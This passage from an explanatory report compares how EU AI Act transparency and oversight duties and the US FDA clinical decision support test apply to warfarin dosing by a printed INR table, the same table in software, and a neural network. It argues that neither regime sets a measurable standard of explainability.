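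Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. A list of the network's inputs may not tell a clinician enough to override a dose well, for example when a patient has just started amiodarone.

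Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to ask the deployer of an AI system for a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them and of the main elements of those decisions. This right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which doesn't include ordinary medical devices, so a patient couldn't use it to ask why a network raised his warfarin dose. Annex III does include a few health uses, such as emergency triage, as well as recruitment and parts of law enforcement, where the British jurors cared most about explanations.

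These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk duties for devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the separate list. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86.

A warfarin-dosing network already on the market by August 2028 could stay there without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

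The European Commission may also narrow these duties before they take effect. The European Union has instructed the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that the Commission can limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including those in Articles 13 and 14.

A bigger change would move medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly. The Commission proposed this in December 2025, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). In March 2026, the European Parliament also supported moving product groups to Section B (IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*), but the July regulation moved only machinery. The Commission's proposal on devices seems not to have become law by December 2026. If it becomes law, transparency rules for a warfarin network would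 have to come from medical device law.

### United States: a test for leaving device regulation

American law uses explainability differently. A developer whose software lets clinicians review the basis of its advice may avoid regulation as a medical device altogether. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out the four conditions in the statute, all of which the software has to meet:

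1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that fails the test counts as a device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it. The agency explains how it interprets the test's conditions in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

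The first condition affects how much patient history a policy can use. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, gives a single laboratory blood glucose result as an example of medical information and continuous glucose monitor readings as an example of a pattern. It describes a continuum between the two. INR tests every few weeks probably count as separate results rather than a pattern, even if a policy uses several. An insulin policy that analyses continuous monitor readings would fail the condition, however simple its rule.

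The third condition is a problem for any dosing software, because the FDA accepts a list of treatment options but treats one specific instruction as directing the professional. Faruq and Deoras explain that the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For an INR of 1.7, however, published rules recommend dose increases from 5% to 20%. A program that recommends exactly 10% could therefore fail the condition, even if it only applies the threshold rule and shows the clinician the whole table. It would be more likely to pass if it listed several reasonable changes.

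For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language how they built it, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing data. These recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software", so a neural network could in principle meet them.

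In one of the FDA's examples, an imaginary program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The program counts as a device because the doctor can't find out exactly which information it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the advice. The first two faults are missing documentation about inputs and testing. A post hoc ranking of the variables could perhaps fix the third, but the FDA doesn't specify how faithful such a ranking has to be.

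The agency also rules out software for urgent decisions, because a professional without time to review the advice is likely to over-rely on it. Software for routine warfarin visits should pass, but software that advises on a patient who is bleeding with an INR of 9 probably wouldn't. This reasoning depends on professionals using their own judgement when they have time and information. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw a heatmap still followed a biased model, which gives some reason to doubt that they will.

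Software that advises patients is a device in any case. That would include websites like the one patients used to manage their own warfarin in the Danish trial.

In 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator published joint, nonbinding principles on transparency for AI that counts as a medical device. The regulators ask developers to describe a device's purpose, development and performance, and its logic when available.

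### A printed table and a neural network

The table shows how both sets of rules apply to a printed INR table and to a network that recommends warfarin doses. The middle column shows how they apply to the same INR table in software, which separates the effect of being readable from the effect of being on paper.

| | Printed INR table | Same table in software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it AI under EU law? | No | Probably not, if people wrote all the rules | Yes |
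| Articles 13 and 14 | Don't apply | Probably don't apply | Apply from August 2028, unless the law changes or an exception applies |
| Patient's right under Article 86 | None | None | None for ordinary dosing |
| US software test | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies |
| Clinician can review the basis | Yes | Yes, if the software shows the table | Possibly, with enough documentation |
| Result in the US if it gives one exact dose | Not covered by the test | Probably a device | Probably a device |

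The EU's AI Act covers machines that infer their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. This distinction separates the first two products from the network, and it doesn't depend on whether a clinician can read them. Some readable systems are still AI. The EU's 2026 regulation lists expert and knowledge-based systems among the AI technologies that assessment bodies may have to examine. Software that runs the three-row table from Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues would be a borderline case, because a computer found the rules even though anyone can read them.

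Neither set of rules would require a clinic to document how a printed table performs. This is a gap because readers can't tell from the three-row table how badly it works for highly sensitive patients. The group results that Article 13 requires "when appropriate" could show such a weakness in a network. A hospital that prints a table still has to choose it responsibly, but it doesn't have to publish any test results.

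Performance documents can miss dangerous mistakes. The median time in range of the Oxford learning policy did not reveal its mistakes at very high INRs. Article 13 would require a developer to report the danger if it was known or foreseeable, but someone would first have to look for it. A clinic can check a written dosing table for such mistakes itself.

### Whether any rule measures explainability

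Sorting the duties by what they concern shows how differently the law treats understanding and performance.

| Duty or recommendation | What it concerns | Is there a required figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic can interpret the output (EU, Article 13) | Understanding | No |
| Information to help explain the output (EU, Article 13) | Understanding | No |
| Person in charge can interpret and override the output (EU, Article 14) | Understanding and control | No |
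| Professional can review the basis (US statute) | Understanding | No |
| Tested accuracy and how the developer measured it (EU, Article 13) | Performance | Yes, but Article 13 sets no minimum |
| Results in particular groups (EU, Article 13) | Performance | When appropriate, with no minimum |
| Data and clinical study results (FDA guidance) | Performance | The FDA recommends describing results but sets no minimum |

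None of these rules sets a measurable standard of explainability. In the EU, the developer of a high-risk system has to report how accurate it is, but not how often its explanations match the model or how many clinicians notice wrong advice. The FDA comes closest by noting that developers may sometimes need usability tests to check whether professionals can review the basis of a recommendation, but it doesn't define a passing result.

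Some flexibility makes sense because a radiologist and a warfarin nurse need different information. But it also lets developers meet the duties to make a system understandable with a plausible chart that nobody has tested. Technical standards could close this gap in Europe. The European Union cites their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, so there is still time to include a test with clinicians. For warfarin, clinicians could review realistic cases, a few of them with wrong doses, and the test would count how many of those errors they catch.
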